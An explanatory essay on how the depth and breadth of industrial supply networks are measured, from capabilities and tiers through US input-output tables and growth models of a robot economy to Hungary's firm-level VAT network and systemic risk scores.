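# Measuring the depth and breadth of industrial supply networks

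## What can be counted: products, suppliers, tiers and capabilities

An industrial supply network is the web of purchases through which firms provide one another with materials, parts, machines and services. Researchers usually draw each firm as a point, with arrows running from sellers to buyers, as in *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023). Each arrow is weighted by the money value of what the buyer takes. Economists use these maps to trace how an earthquake or a war in one place halts production in another, and companies use them to look for weaknesses among their suppliers.

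No one has mapped the entire industrial supply network. An aircraft can involve thousands of firms and millions of parts, and each firm knows little beyond its own suppliers. Mungo and colleagues found that the main data sets known in 2023 covered fewer than 3 million firms in total, under 1 percent of an estimated 300 million worldwide. Partial counts come from national accounts, tax records, one carmaker's supplier lists, customs codes, parts catalogues, and engineering studies of factories that could copy themselves. These sources count different things, and their totals range from dozens to millions.

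The prospect of fully automated industry has given those totals a new use. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe robot factories that build more robot factories, which could multiply physical output once machines can do all manual work. They expect reproduction to come from a whole array of machines across many factories, making parts for machines that make parts for machines, rather than from any single robot copying itself. Such an array is a self-expanding robot economy, in which machines do all the work of making more machines, including the robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that its output could double roughly every year. It would have to make, import or design away every input it uses, so the number of distinct abilities needed to produce those inputs affects how hard it would be to start.

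### Seven firms and a pump

Suppose a small economy makes water pumps. A pump needs a casing, a shaft and bearings. One firm assembles the pumps, one makes casings, one makes shafts and three make bearings. All five parts makers buy their steel from the same mill.

| Product | Firms | Place in the network | Abilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 1 | final assembler | assembly |
| Casing | 1 | tier one | casting, turning |
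| Shaft | 1 | tier one | turning, heat treatment, grinding |
| Bearings | 3 | tier one | turning, heat treatment, grinding, assembly |
| Steel | 1 | tier two | steelmaking |

(Turning means cutting a workpiece as it spins on a lathe.) The economy has 5 products, 7 firms, 2 tiers and about 6 abilities, and all four figures describe the same pump.

A supplier's tier is its distance from the final assembler. Tier 1 suppliers sell directly to the assembler, tier 2 suppliers sell to tier 1, and so on. The numbering varies between authors. *Critical demand in a stochastic model of flows in supply networks* (Feld and Barthelemy, 2025) calls the manufacturer tier 1, which would put the steel mill in tier 3. Depth is the number of successive production stages behind a finished good. The pump has two, steelmaking and parts making. Breadth is the number of distinct inputs, suppliers or skills that a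 good or an economy draws on. Any figure for breadth needs to specify what is counted and how far upstream the count goes, because the pump draws directly on 3 products from 5 firms, but on 4 products from 6 firms once steel is included.

Concentration is the degree to which one input comes from few suppliers or few places. The standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each supplier's share. If a pump maker buys bearings equally from three suppliers, the index for bearings is 1/3. If all three suppliers buy their steel from the same mill, the index for steel is 1, the maximum. A pump maker who looks only at tier one would miss that all three suppliers stop if the mill stops. The index also doesn't reflect what the goods are. Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011) note in *The Network Structure of Economic Output* that a country exporting 10 percent bananas and 90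 percent mangoes gets the same score as one exporting 10 percent motorcycles and 90 percent aircraft engines.

For a robot economy, which input is scarce can matter more than how many inputs there are. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* finds that most robot components do not limit output. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that trades a motor's speed for force, which limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

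The count of suppliers also depends on whether each point in the network represents a plant, a firm, a parent company or an industry. Using Japanese data, *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024) compares a network of 157,537 firms and 480,507 links with one of 183,951 establishments, which are individual sites such as plants or offices. The establishment network has only 17 percent more points but nearly twice as many links, 919,982. The extra links are partly inferred, because the raw records cover trade between firms, not between their sites.

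### Why products are not capabilities

The abilities in the pump table are capabilities, meaning abilities that production needs and that other abilities cannot replace, such as grinding steel to a micrometre. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) calls them "non-fungible inputs". The usual analogy comes from *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009), where capabilities are Lego pieces, products are models, and a country is a bucket of pieces. A country can make any product for which it has all the capabilities.

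Hausmann and Hidalgo turned the picture into a formula. Let C be 1 if country c has capability a and 0 if it lacks it, and let P be 1 if product p requires that capability and 0 if it does not. Country c makes product p exactly when

Σₐ C(c,a) · P(p,a) = Σₐ P(p,a),

that is, when the number of required capabilities it has equals the number required. One missing piece brings output to zero. The pump economy without grinding loses its shafts and bearings, and therefore its pumps, although five of its six capabilities are intact.

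Under this rule, the number of products can grow without adding capabilities. Anyone who can make the shaft and assemble the pump can already make the bearings, so bearings add a product but no capability. Couplings, pulleys and axles would bring the total to eight products, still with six capabilities. A rubber seal, by contrast, would add one product and at least two capabilities, compounding rubber and moulding it. Six capabilities allow 63 non-empty combinations, and any number of products can share the same combination.

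Real industries overlap in the same way. *From Products to Capabilities* (Schetter, Diodato and colleagues, 2024) uses occupations as a stand-in for capabilities and matches 444 of them to 88 American goods-producing industries. The average industry uses about 126 of the occupations, and the average occupation appears in about 25 of the industries. Adding up the occupations used in each industry would therefore give a total of about 11,000, although only 444 are distinct.

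The number of capabilities in a given list depends on two decisions, one of which is how to treat substitutes. A firm could weld the pump's casing from plate instead of casting it, so neither casting nor welding is indispensable. Hausmann and Hidalgo assume that such alternatives have already been grouped together until no substitution remains between the groups, so "casting" in the table has to mean casting or anything that could replace it. They do not carry out this grouping on a real list.

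The other decision is how finely to divide capabilities. Engineers define a capability as a production function, such as drilling, independent of the machine that performs it. *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing* (2022) adds that the description should include the constraints on the job. A shop that can grind to a tenth of a millimetre often cannot grind to a micrometre, so the two could be counted as separate capabilities. Splitting the pump's six capabilities by tolerance and size could easily double the count without any change to the pump, which is why the figure is "about" six.

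Economists and engineers also count different things as capabilities. Hidalgo and Hausmann include property rights, regulation and infrastructure, but leave out anything a country can import, because such inputs do little to determine where production can take place. This definition suits the study of why some countries are poor. A robot economy with restricted access to trade would need many of the inputs it leaves out, and might do without some of the institutions.

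### When the mill needs pumps

Steel mills use pumps to move cooling water. If we add an arrow from the pump maker to the mill in the example, the tier count never ends. The parts makers are in tier one and the mill is in tier two, but the pump maker is now also in tier three as the mill's supplier, its own suppliers are in tier four, and so on. The economy still has 5 products, 7 firms and 6 capabilities, so breadth can still be counted when a network contains a loop, but depth cannot be measured by simply counting stages.

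Some modellers, including Feld and Barthelemy, assume that supply networks have no loops. Feld and Barthelemy base this partly on an earlier study of 21 companies' supply networks, about 185,000 points in all, in which firms in the same tier rarely traded with each other. That evidence does not cover the pump example, where the loop comes from a sale between firms at opposite ends of the chain.

Such loops are common in national data. *Hierarchical communities in the walnut structure of the Japanese production network* (Chakraborty, Kichikawa and colleagues, 2018) maps 1,066,037 Japanese firms and nearly 5 million links between them. Of these firms, 530,174 (49.7 percent) form a core in which a path of sales leads from every firm to every other. Inside the core, Toyota Motor, its parts supplier Denso and the machinery maker Toyota Industries trade in a circle. Another 20.6 percent of firms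 feed the core from upstream. Tracing all the direct and indirect suppliers of a core firm such as Toyota would therefore include the whole core and every firm upstream of it, some 750,000 firms or 70 percent of the network. Most would have little to do with cars, since a firm that sells office chairs to Denso counts as upstream of Toyota. The data come from firms naming their five main suppliers and five main customers, and any missing links could only enlarge the core.

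The same Japanese network has unlimited depth when measured by the longest path, but it is shallow when measured by the shortest. About 97 percent of the upstream firms sell directly to the core, and none is more than four sales away from it.

Nakatani and Aoki (2026), in *Disentangling Large-Scale Supply Networks*, replace the count of tiers with a height for each firm. Where trade runs one way, the method tries to place the seller exactly one unit above the buyer, and it chooses all the heights together so as to minimise

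Σ (height of seller − height of buyer − 1)²

over all the links. A score called R² then gives the share of the pattern that the heights explain. The original pump network scores a perfect 1, with the mill at height 2, the parts makers at 1 and the pump maker at 0. Once the mill buys pumps, the best heights are about 1.14, 0.57 and 0, and R² drops to 0.42. The order survives, but the distances lose most of their meaning. One weakness shows up even at this scale: the method registers the direction of a one-way sale and not its size, so a mill that buys one pump a year lowers the score as much as a mill that buys a thousand.

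Nakatani and Aoki applied the method to 629,098 Japanese firms and divided them into 27 clusters. R² was at least 0.71 in 26 of these, so there is a rough order from upstream to downstream within most branches of the economy. Tiers fit worst in the remaining cluster, where R² was about 0.53. It contains some 98,000 firms, including the major carmakers and suppliers of steel, metal products and production machinery. A robot economy would depend most on these industries.

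### Three meanings of "how many"

A loop is also hard to start. If making steel requires pumps and making pumps requires steel, the first pump has to come from outside the loop. The more such requirements there are, the more has to be in place at once. In a model that Hidalgo and Stojkoski trace to William Shockley and Michael Kremer, output is the product of the chances of success at every step. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, six steps all succeed 74 percent of the time and a hundred steps 0.6 percent of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which probably understates the chances for machines, because a control system that has learned to turn shafts has likely learned much of what it needs to grind them. Even so, it matters whether 60 or 60,000 capabilities are needed, and "the number of capabilities" can mean three things.

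The count can include everything that today's economy uses. National statistics come closest to this count, but it is too high for a robot economy. Binder points out that an automated industrial sector can grow quickly whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

A supply network can mean everything needed to make one good, such as a pump or a humanoid robot. In principle this is narrower than the whole economy, but because the network has loops, tracing the inputs takes in most of the economy unless someone decides where to stop. A list of what goes into a product also tends to omit the equipment that makes it. The pump table contains no lathe, furnace or grinding machine, though all of these wear out.

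It can also mean the smallest set of capabilities that can reproduce itself, including its machines. This is the number that matters for a self-expanding robot economy, and it is the hardest to observe because no existing economy was designed to be that small. A related measure, closure, is the share of its parts, materials and machines that a system can make itself. Extending the pump economy towards such a set shows roughly how uneven the additions would be. A simple lathe adds dozens of new parts, including a cast bed, a turned spindle, ground slideways and bearings, but making them mostly requires capabilities already in the table. Its electric motor adds copper refining and coil winding. Computer control would add chipmaking, which has a long supply network of its own.

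Designers can shorten the list. A manufacturing engineer, commenting on the January 2026 post *the economy is a graph not a pipeline* on the forum LessWrong, says that wiring harnesses still require manual work, and that electric-car makers already replace some flexible cables with rigid stamped conductors that machines can stack and bolt. The post argues that an automated core of mining and manufacturing could grow almost on its own, trading for the few things it could not make, such as semiconductors or rare earths.

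One commenter objected that nearly everything lies within a few steps of the same staples, such as steel, concrete and copper wire, so the core would have to match the economy of a large country. The engineer agreed it would be very big, but thought it would be far smaller than present-day manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. Neither gave a count, and their disagreement was partly about scale. A core could be small in tonnage and still need nearly every capability a large country has.

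## Input-output tables: the United States in about 400 industries

An input-output table records, in money, what each industry in a country buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief compiled the first modern ones for the United States, covering 1919, 1929 and 1939. Because these tables cover the whole economy, including services, they are a natural source for estimating the size of an automated industrial core. Binder used one to estimate that a robot economy could double its output about once a year. The tables are also coarse, grouping the millions of products that American firms make into about 400 industries.

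### What one cell holds

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its most detailed tables only for years ending in 2 or 7, when the Census Bureau runs its Economic Census of businesses. BEA (2023) tied the 2017 table to that year's census and divided the economy into about 402 industries and commodities. The 2017 table was still the latest detailed one in August 2026 because, as Binder notes, each takes years to build. BEA also publishes tables with 138, 71 or 15 industry groups.

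BEA's statisticians start from the figures that businesses already keep on their sales and their spending on materials, services and wages. They add up these figures for each industry, reconcile the totals and enter the results in two tables. The make table shows which commodities each industry produces, and the use table shows which commodities each industry buys. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. I-O Accounts* compares the use table to a set of recipes. The bakery column, for example, lists the dollars of flour, eggs and yeast that bakeries used. Below the ingredients, the column lists value added (wages, taxes and profits). The column total is the industry's output.

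Each cell is a total in dollars. The cell where the steel row meets a machinery industry's column, for example, gives what all American plants in that industry spent on steel in 2017. It doesn't show how many grades of steel they bought or how many mills sold it. It includes both domestic and imported steel, although BEA also publishes separate tables of imports.

Dividing each cell by the buying industry's output gives a technical coefficient, the dollars of an input used per dollar of output. These coefficients form a matrix, A. Using one year's purchases as a model of production requires two assumptions. The first, homogeneity, is that each industry uses a single mix of inputs. The second, proportionality, is that inputs scale with output, so 50 percent more output takes 50 percent more of every input.

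BEA describes homogeneity as a goal, since most industries make several things. Petrochemicals are an extreme case. Jackson, Aroca and colleagues found in *Beyond Commodities and Industries* (2024) that petrochemicals made up only 36 percent of the petrochemical industry's output in 2002, and that other industries produced more than half of all petrochemicals. BEA describes how it adjusts for this in *Mathematical Derivation of the Total Requirements Tables for Input-Output Analysis* (2017). When a secondary product needs very different inputs from an industry's main product, the statisticians move it and its inputs to the industry that mainly makes it. They then multiply matrix B, which lists the commodities each industry uses per dollar of output, by matrix D, which lists each industry's share in making each commodity. The result, BD, gives the inputs per dollar of each commodity. It would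 equal A if every industry made one commodity and no two industries made the same one.

The number of rows has depended more on the statisticians' needs and resources than on the complexity of the economy. The first official table, for 1939, had 95 sectors. Political hostility to a tool that Soviet planners also used halted the programme in 1954, and it resumed with 85 industries for 1958. As users asked for more detail and the census widened its coverage, the count rose to 367 for 1963 and 537 for 1977. The 2017 table has a quarter fewer rows than the 1977 one, which does not mean that American industry lost a quarter of its capabilities.

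### Adding up the rounds of purchases

A coefficient covers only direct purchases. Leontief's method also captures what the suppliers buy, what their suppliers buy, and so on. Consider an economy with two industries, where sellers are in rows and buyers in columns:

| Per dollar of output | Steel industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Buys steel | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Buys machinery | 0.4 | 0.1 |
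| Value added | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose a customer orders a dollar of steel. To make it, the steel industry buys 20 cents of steel and 40 cents of machinery, 60 cents in all. The makers of those inputs in turn buy 16 cents of steel and 12 cents of machinery, 28 cents in all. The next round comes to about 14 cents and the one after that to 7. Each round is the previous one multiplied by A, so the total output needed is

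I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix, which stands for the original order. The right-hand side is the Leontief inverse, or total requirements matrix. The formula is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), and the sum is finite because each industry spends less than a dollar on inputs per dollar of output. Here I − A has 0.8 and −0.3 in its top row and −0.4 and 0.9 in its bottom row. Its determinant is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the inverse is:

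| Output required | Per dollar of steel delivered | Per dollar of machinery delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Machinery | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Column sum | 2.17 | 1.83 |

Delivering one dollar of steel to a final customer takes $1.50 of steel production and 67 cents of machinery production. Steel and machinery buy from each other, and this kind of loop made it impossible to count tiers in the pump economy. These totals can still be calculated because each round of purchases is smaller than the last.

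In a real table, the rounds of purchases link almost every sector to almost every other. An older BEA table, *Table 4.—Commodity-by-Commodity*, shows that a dollar of livestock products requires about $1.21 of livestock output, since farmers buy animals and animal products from one another, and that a dollar of coal requires 0.06 cents of livestock. Counting the non-zero entries in a column would give nearly the total number of sectors, whether the product is coal or cars, so the inverse is of little use for counting how many inputs a product needs.

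It works much better for predicting quantities of a bulk material. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950, and according to Binder the projection was within a couple of percentage points.

### How many stages lie behind a product

The column sums measure depth. Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, defines the number of stages N behind a product j by

N(j) = 1 + Σᵢ A(i,j) · N(i),

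where A(i,j) is the amount of input i per dollar of product j. A product without purchased inputs has one stage. Any other product has one stage plus those of its inputs, weighted by cost. Solving these equations for all products at once gives the column sums of the Leontief inverse.

Fally proves that N is also an average of stage numbers weighted by the value added at each stage. For a dollar of steel in the example, the steel mill itself adds 40 cents, its direct suppliers 32 cents, and their suppliers 13.6 cents. Carrying on in this way gives

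1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.32 + 3 × 0.136 + … = 2.17.

Fally found that production in the United States averaged fewer than two stages between 1947 and 2002, and that the average fell by more than 10 percent over the period. The growth of services explains part of the fall, but the average also fell for goods. Value added shifted towards industries close to the consumer, especially those that use more skilled labour and advertising, so the trend is poor evidence that factories became simpler. If a shoe company spends more on design and marketing and raises its price to match, N falls even though the shoe goes through the same steps.

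A companion measure, upstreamness, counts the stages between an industry and the final user. Antràs, Chor and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows*, define it as

U(i) = 1 + Σⱼ s(i,j) · U(j),

where s(i,j) is the share of industry i's output that industry j buys. They calculated it for 426 American industries in 2002 and found a mean of 2.09. Nineteen industries sold only to final users and scored exactly 1. Carmaking scored 1.0003, iron and steel mills 3.36, primary copper 4.35 and petrochemicals 4.65, the highest.

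Jackson and colleagues object that this calculation treats the rows of the use table as industries when they are commodities. The figure for petrochemicals therefore mixes up an industry with a product, and the two overlap by less than half. Correcting the error changes the results substantially for some industries but hardly at all for others.

Average propagation length applies the same idea to a pair of industries. It is the average number of sales that an input passes through on its way from industry i to industry j, weighted by money:

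APL(i,j) = Σₖ k · Aᵏ(i,j) / Σₖ Aᵏ(i,j), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Aᵏ(i,j) is the amount that arrives after exactly k sales. In the example, a dollar of machinery takes 50 cents of steel in total, 30 cents directly and 20 cents by longer routes, and the average length is 1.83 sales. Machinery also has 1.83 stages, but this is a coincidence. Dietzenbacher and Romero worked on this measure in 2007, and Jackson and colleagues describe their results as virtually identical to upstreamness.

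N and upstreamness are closely tied. If final customers in the example buy only machinery, upstreamness is 1.58 for machinery and 2.83 for steel. Machinery makers contribute 80 percent of the value added and steelmakers 20 percent, so average upstreamness weighted by value added is 1.83, the same as N for machinery. Fally shows that in an economy without foreign trade, this average always equals the average of N weighted by final purchases, and that both equal total sales divided by GDP.

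An economy's average depth can therefore be calculated without industry detail, so it cannot measure breadth. A teaching example in BEA's handbook has only two sectors, goods and services. Meeting final demand of $6,234 billion takes $10,823 billion of output, a ratio of 1.74, which is in the same range as figures from tables with hundreds of industries.

### Why ten tiers can average two stages

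Picture ten plants in a line, each of which spends half its revenue on parts from the plant behind it. The last plant sells a product for a dollar and pays its supplier 50 cents. That supplier pays 25 cents to the next, and so on back to the tenth plant, which receives 0.2 cents. The number of stages is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 = 1.998.

Adding ninety more plants would raise the figure only to 2.000, so an average of two stages is compatible with the ten-tier chains that Toyota found when it mapped its suppliers after the 2011 earthquake. The average is weighted by money, most of which goes to firms near the end of the chain, so a distant supplier of a cheap part has almost no effect on it, even when every car needs the part.

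Adding suppliers side by side doesn't change N. Fally borrows a distinction between "snakes", in which plants work one after another, and "spiders", in which many suppliers feed one assembler. N measures only the length of the snake. A plant that spends 50 cents per dollar of sales on simple parts has 1.5 stages whether it buys one kind of part or five hundred.

The number of stages also depends on how production is divided among plants. BEA's data refer to plants, so a sale between two plants of the same company adds a stage, but operations within one plant do not. If the pump maker in the earlier example moved casting, turning and grinding into its own building, the number of stages would fall, although the economy would still need the same capabilities.

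For a robot economy, the most serious omission is equipment. National accountants treat the purchase of a lathe as investment, which is a final use, so steel that goes into a shaft counts as an input to the shaft but the lathe that turns it does not. The technical coefficients therefore leave out equipment, as the pump table does.

### How fast could the whole table grow?

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts the machines back. The calculation asks how fast an economy could expand if robots and computers did all the work, production methods stayed as they were in 2017, and all output went into further growth. If x lists the output of every sector, the condition is

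x = Ax + Wx + gKx.

Ax is what the sectors use up as inputs, K is the stock of equipment and buildings needed per dollar of annual output, W is the yearly replacement of what wears out, and g is the growth rate. Nothing is left for consumers or for export. The problem is to find a mix of sectors that can all grow at the same rate while each sector's output equals the total use of it. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, (I − A − W)x = gKx, and a theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees one solution in which every sector has positive output. The g in that solution is called the von Neumann growth rate, and it is the fastest steady growth the recipes allow.

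In the two-industry economy, suppose that steelmakers need $2 of machinery as equipment for each dollar of annual output, that machinery makers need 75 cents, and that a tenth of all equipment wears out each year. For every dollar of machinery, the economy must make 37.5 cents of steel to supply both industries. The two industries use up 25 cents of the machinery as inputs, which leaves 75 cents. They hold $1.50 of equipment between them, and replacing what wears out takes 15 cents. The remaining 60 cents increase the stock of equipment by 40 percent a year, so g is 0.40 and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.40, or about 1.7 years.

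For the real calculation, Binder took A from the 2017 use table, keeping the 398 commodities that have an industry of the same name. K came from BEA's fixed-asset accounts, which divide the capital stock into about 60 types, such as metalworking machinery, trucks and factory buildings. Binder matched each type to the commodity that supplies it. Two more sectors, robots and computing, replace human labour, and each industry buys from them in proportion to its wage bill. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000.

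| Growth rate per year | Plants run as now | Plants staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Adding consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to run between the two right-hand columns. Without consumption but with all the other costs, that implies a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years. The result is not very sensitive to the price of automation. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, with plants running as they do now and no other costs, the doubling time would be 2.1 years.

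In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of output today to 17.1 percent, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. The transition would take time because the present economy makes too few of the machines that make machines. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again.

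The calculation assumes a working version of every recipe from the start, so it does not measure how many capabilities the economy needs. It does address part of the debate over how large an automated core must be. If the recipes are right, a core that has all of them can grow quickly on its own output, whatever its initial size. Binder later went through the table row by row, removing purchases that exist only because people work in an industry, such as office space and payroll services. The growth rate rose, which suggests that a robot economy could drop some of what the table lists. However, Binder pruned the table by cost, so the result does not show how many inputs must stay.

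### From 398 sectors to 45

Merging industries averages the mix of inputs they use, and the average may not describe any real factory. For example, a sector that combines grey iron castings with jet engine blades has one coefficient for nickel, which is too high for the castings and too low for the blades. Economists call this distortion aggregation error.

Binder's study includes a rough test of how much the number of sectors matters. With 398 sectors and free labour, the American growth rate is 0.61 per year. A model of the same country with 45 sectors, based on OECD data, gives 0.54, about 11 percent lower. Binder attributes the difference to averaging industries that need a lot of capital with industries that need little, which hides some of the fastest routes to growth.

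The comparison is imperfect because the 45-sector model also uses a different year and different capital data. Binder's 71-sector version, which also uses BEA data, gives 0.57. The 398-sector model is less detailed than it looks, because BEA reports capital stocks for only about 70 industries and each sector is assigned the capital needs of its parent group. Since the growth rate depends mainly on capital, all three versions miss much of the relevant variation.

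Even so, ordinary aggregation error seems to have fairly little effect on the growth estimate, at least down to 398 sectors. Increasing the number of sectors almost ninefold changed the estimate by about a tenth. Because the estimate changes so little with the number of sectors, it is useless for measuring breadth and cannot be used to tell whether the true number of distinct inputs is 400 or 400,000.

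Fally shows that stage counts are robust under a narrower condition. An industry's N is correct on average if the number of stages behind its products does not depend on who buys them. The condition fails if, for example, carmakers buy steel that has been through more plants than the steel bought by builders. Checking it requires records of individual firms or plants. Flaaen, Kamal and colleagues (2024) have started to use such records, from confidential Census Bureau data, as a benchmark for measures of international supply chains that rely on national tables.

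### Cheap inputs and crowded sectors

Suppose that of the 10 cents machinery makers spend on machinery per dollar of output, a tenth of a cent goes to grinding wheels. Nobody can finish a precision bearing without grinding wheels, so under Hausmann and Hidalgo's all-or-nothing rule, the machines that need such bearings could not be built. But deleting the grinding wheels from the table raises the calculated growth rate of the two-industry economy from 40 to 40.07 percent a year, because machinery makers then appear to have slightly lower costs.

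Leontief's equations fix the proportions of inputs, so every listed input is indispensable. If grinding wheels had their own row and no industry could supply them, the model economy could not grow. But an analyst would have to add that row and specify that the wheels were unavailable. The usual calculation assumes that every sector expands as much as the others require.

Within a sector the assumption is reversed, and a dollar of any product can replace a dollar of any other. High-precision reducers, the gearboxes that Epoch AI identified as the main limit on humanoid robot production, belong to a category that also covers ordinary gears and speed changers, so a shortage of reducers would not show up as long as the category as a whole had enough capacity. Binder's model also has no separate list of inputs for the robot industry. It uses a weighted average of the inputs to machinery (40 percent),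 electronics (30 percent), motor vehicles (20 percent) and electrical equipment (10 percent). That is a reasonable way to estimate what a robot costs, but it leaves out any parts that robots need and those four industries do not use.

Imports raise a similar problem. The table counts foreign parts among an industry's inputs, and Binder's closed-economy model treats them all as made in the United States with American recipes. The model does not account for whether any American plant can make a given part.

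Readers of Binder's study have challenged it most on semiconductors. One commenter suggested that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, though probably not enough to prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a fairly small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. The commenter was not convinced that money could expand so complex an industry by that much, and thought the limit might appear at the fourth doubling even if it did not appear at the first.

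Binder's argument is strong if the difficulty of expanding chip production is roughly in line with its cost, but the table has no information on that. Another commenter asked whether the worry was about all chips or only the most advanced ones, since the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns might be hard to make more of, while production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand. The 2017 table puts all of these chips in one row.

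Binder conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector but said that this should be easy to fix. Splitting a row is simple once there are cost figures for each part. Knowing which of the 398 rows to split is harder, because nobody will separate out an input they don't suspect of being a bottleneck.

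## Firm-to-firm records: Hungary's tax data and other national networks

Tax records can break the rows of an input-output table down into single firms. Most countries charge value-added tax (VAT), which firms collect at every stage of production, and some require firms to name the other party to each business sale. Combining these reports produces a map of nearly every domestic supplier and customer and the payments between them. The map can reveal small firms that large ones depend on, even where nobody suspected a bottleneck. Hungary has one of the best-studied maps. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used it to estimate how much of the country's output would stop if a given firm closed.

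### From tax returns to a network

The Hungarian tax office collects the VAT on what each firm sold to each of its trading partners. Dividing the tax by the tax rate gives the value of the sales, so at a rate of 27 percent, €27 of tax corresponds to €100 of sales. These values form a matrix W, where W(i,j) is the value that firm i supplied to firm j in a year. The matrix resembles the use table of the national accounts, with firms in place of industries. Researchers cannot build one this way for the United States, which is the only OECD country without a VAT.

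Hungary's tax data used to leave out small trading relationships. Until 2018, firms had to report a trading partner only if the VAT between them exceeded 1 million forints a year, about €3,000. That corresponds to sales of 3.7 million forints, which Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026), in *Firm-level production networks*, put at 83 percent of Hungary's GDP per person. If a pump maker spent €5,000 a year on grinding wheels, the data would not have shown who supplied them. The threshold fell to a tenth of that level in 2018 and was removed in 2020.

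In the preprint of the Hungarian study, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) thinned the records further by keeping a link only if the two firms traded at least twice, with 90 days or more between the first and last deal. Only 54 percent of links passed, though these carried 93 percent of the trade by value. The rule makes sense for a study of how shortages spread between regular partners, but it removes equipment purchases that matter for a robot economy. Unlike technical coefficients, networks built from tax records probably include such purchases, as Bacilieri and colleagues note, but the rule would drop the link between a firm that buys one lathe every ten years and its supplier.

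The Hungarian data exclude all foreign trade. Hungary is a small, open economy, and the recorded sales cover only 60 percent of firms' revenue, while the recorded purchases cover 76 percent of their material costs. Joining national maps would help, but Pichler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* that the existing ones are not connected.

The Hungarian records also give the value of each sale but not the product. Diem and colleagues therefore assume, as economists usually do, that each firm makes a single product, which they infer from its industry class. The European classification, NACE, has 615 classes at its finest level. Under this assumption, a firm that makes both pumps and garden furniture stops making both when it runs out of bearings. About 30 percent of the firms had no recorded class in 2017 and went into a catch-all category.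 Buying through a wholesaler also hides the product, since a pump maker that gets its bearings this way appears to buy wholesale services.

### Closing one firm at a time

The economic systemic risk index (ESRI) is the share of its output that a network would lose if one firm closed and nobody replaced its supplies or its orders. Suppose the mill in the pump economy sells steel worth 20 units a year: 8 to the casing maker, 6 to the shaft maker and 2 to each of the three bearing makers. The casing and shaft makers each sell 25 to the pump maker, and the bearing makers sell it 10 each. The pump maker sells 100 to a waterworks, which supplies only households. Total sales between firms are 200.

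The simulation starts by setting the closed firm's output to zero. It then passes the shortage down to customers. If h is the fraction of normal output that a firm can still produce, and all its inputs are essential, its new level is set by whichever input is scarcest:

h(i) = minₖ [1 − Σⱼ σ(j) · Λ(j,i) · (1 − h(j))].

The sum runs over all suppliers j of input k. Λ(j,i) is supplier j's share of firm i's purchases of that input. The factor σ(j) represents how hard supplier j is to replace. It equals the supplier's normal sales divided by what all firms in its industry class can still sell, capped at 1.

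If the shaft maker closes, no other firm makes shafts, so σ is 1 and the pump maker stops. If one bearing maker closes, the other two can still sell 20 between them, so σ is 10/20, or one half. The closed firm supplied a third of the pump maker's bearings, so pump output falls by 1/2 × 1/3, or one sixth.

Lost demand travels the other way. A supplier's output falls in proportion to the orders it loses, so the mill loses 6 of its 20 units when the shaft maker closes and 2 when a bearing maker closes. The program repeats both calculations, to customers' customers and suppliers' suppliers, until no firm's output changes by more than one percentage point. Each firm ends at the lower of its two levels, and the index adds up the losses, weighting each firm by its sales s to other firms:

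ESRI = Σᵢ (s(i) / Σₗ s(l)) · (1 − h(i)).

| Firm that closes | Its sales | Output lost in the network | ESRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Casing maker | 25 | 133 | 66.5% |
| Shaft maker | 25 | 131 | 65.5% |
| One bearing maker | 10 | 28.7 | 14.3% |
| Steel mill | 20 | 200 | 100% |

The mill has a tenth of the pump maker's sales but the same score. The example also shows a weakness in the program, which calculates shortages and lost orders separately. A firm that stops for lack of one input therefore never cancels its orders for the others. When the shaft maker closes and the pump maker stops, the casing and bearing makers lose their only customer, but the program keeps them running at full output. As a result, it calculates a loss of 65.5 percent for the pump economy instead of a total collapse. Diem and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

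In the 2017 Hungarian network of 91,595 firms, 32 firms (0.035 percent) scored about 23 percent each. Another 133 scored above 1 percent, and the remaining 99.8 percent of firms scored below 1 percent. The 32 scores overlap because nearly the same group of firms fails in each case. About two thirds of the 32 buy essential inputs from one another in loops, so when one stops, they all stop. The other third supply firms in the loops. The pump economy would behave the same way if the mill could not run without new pumps.

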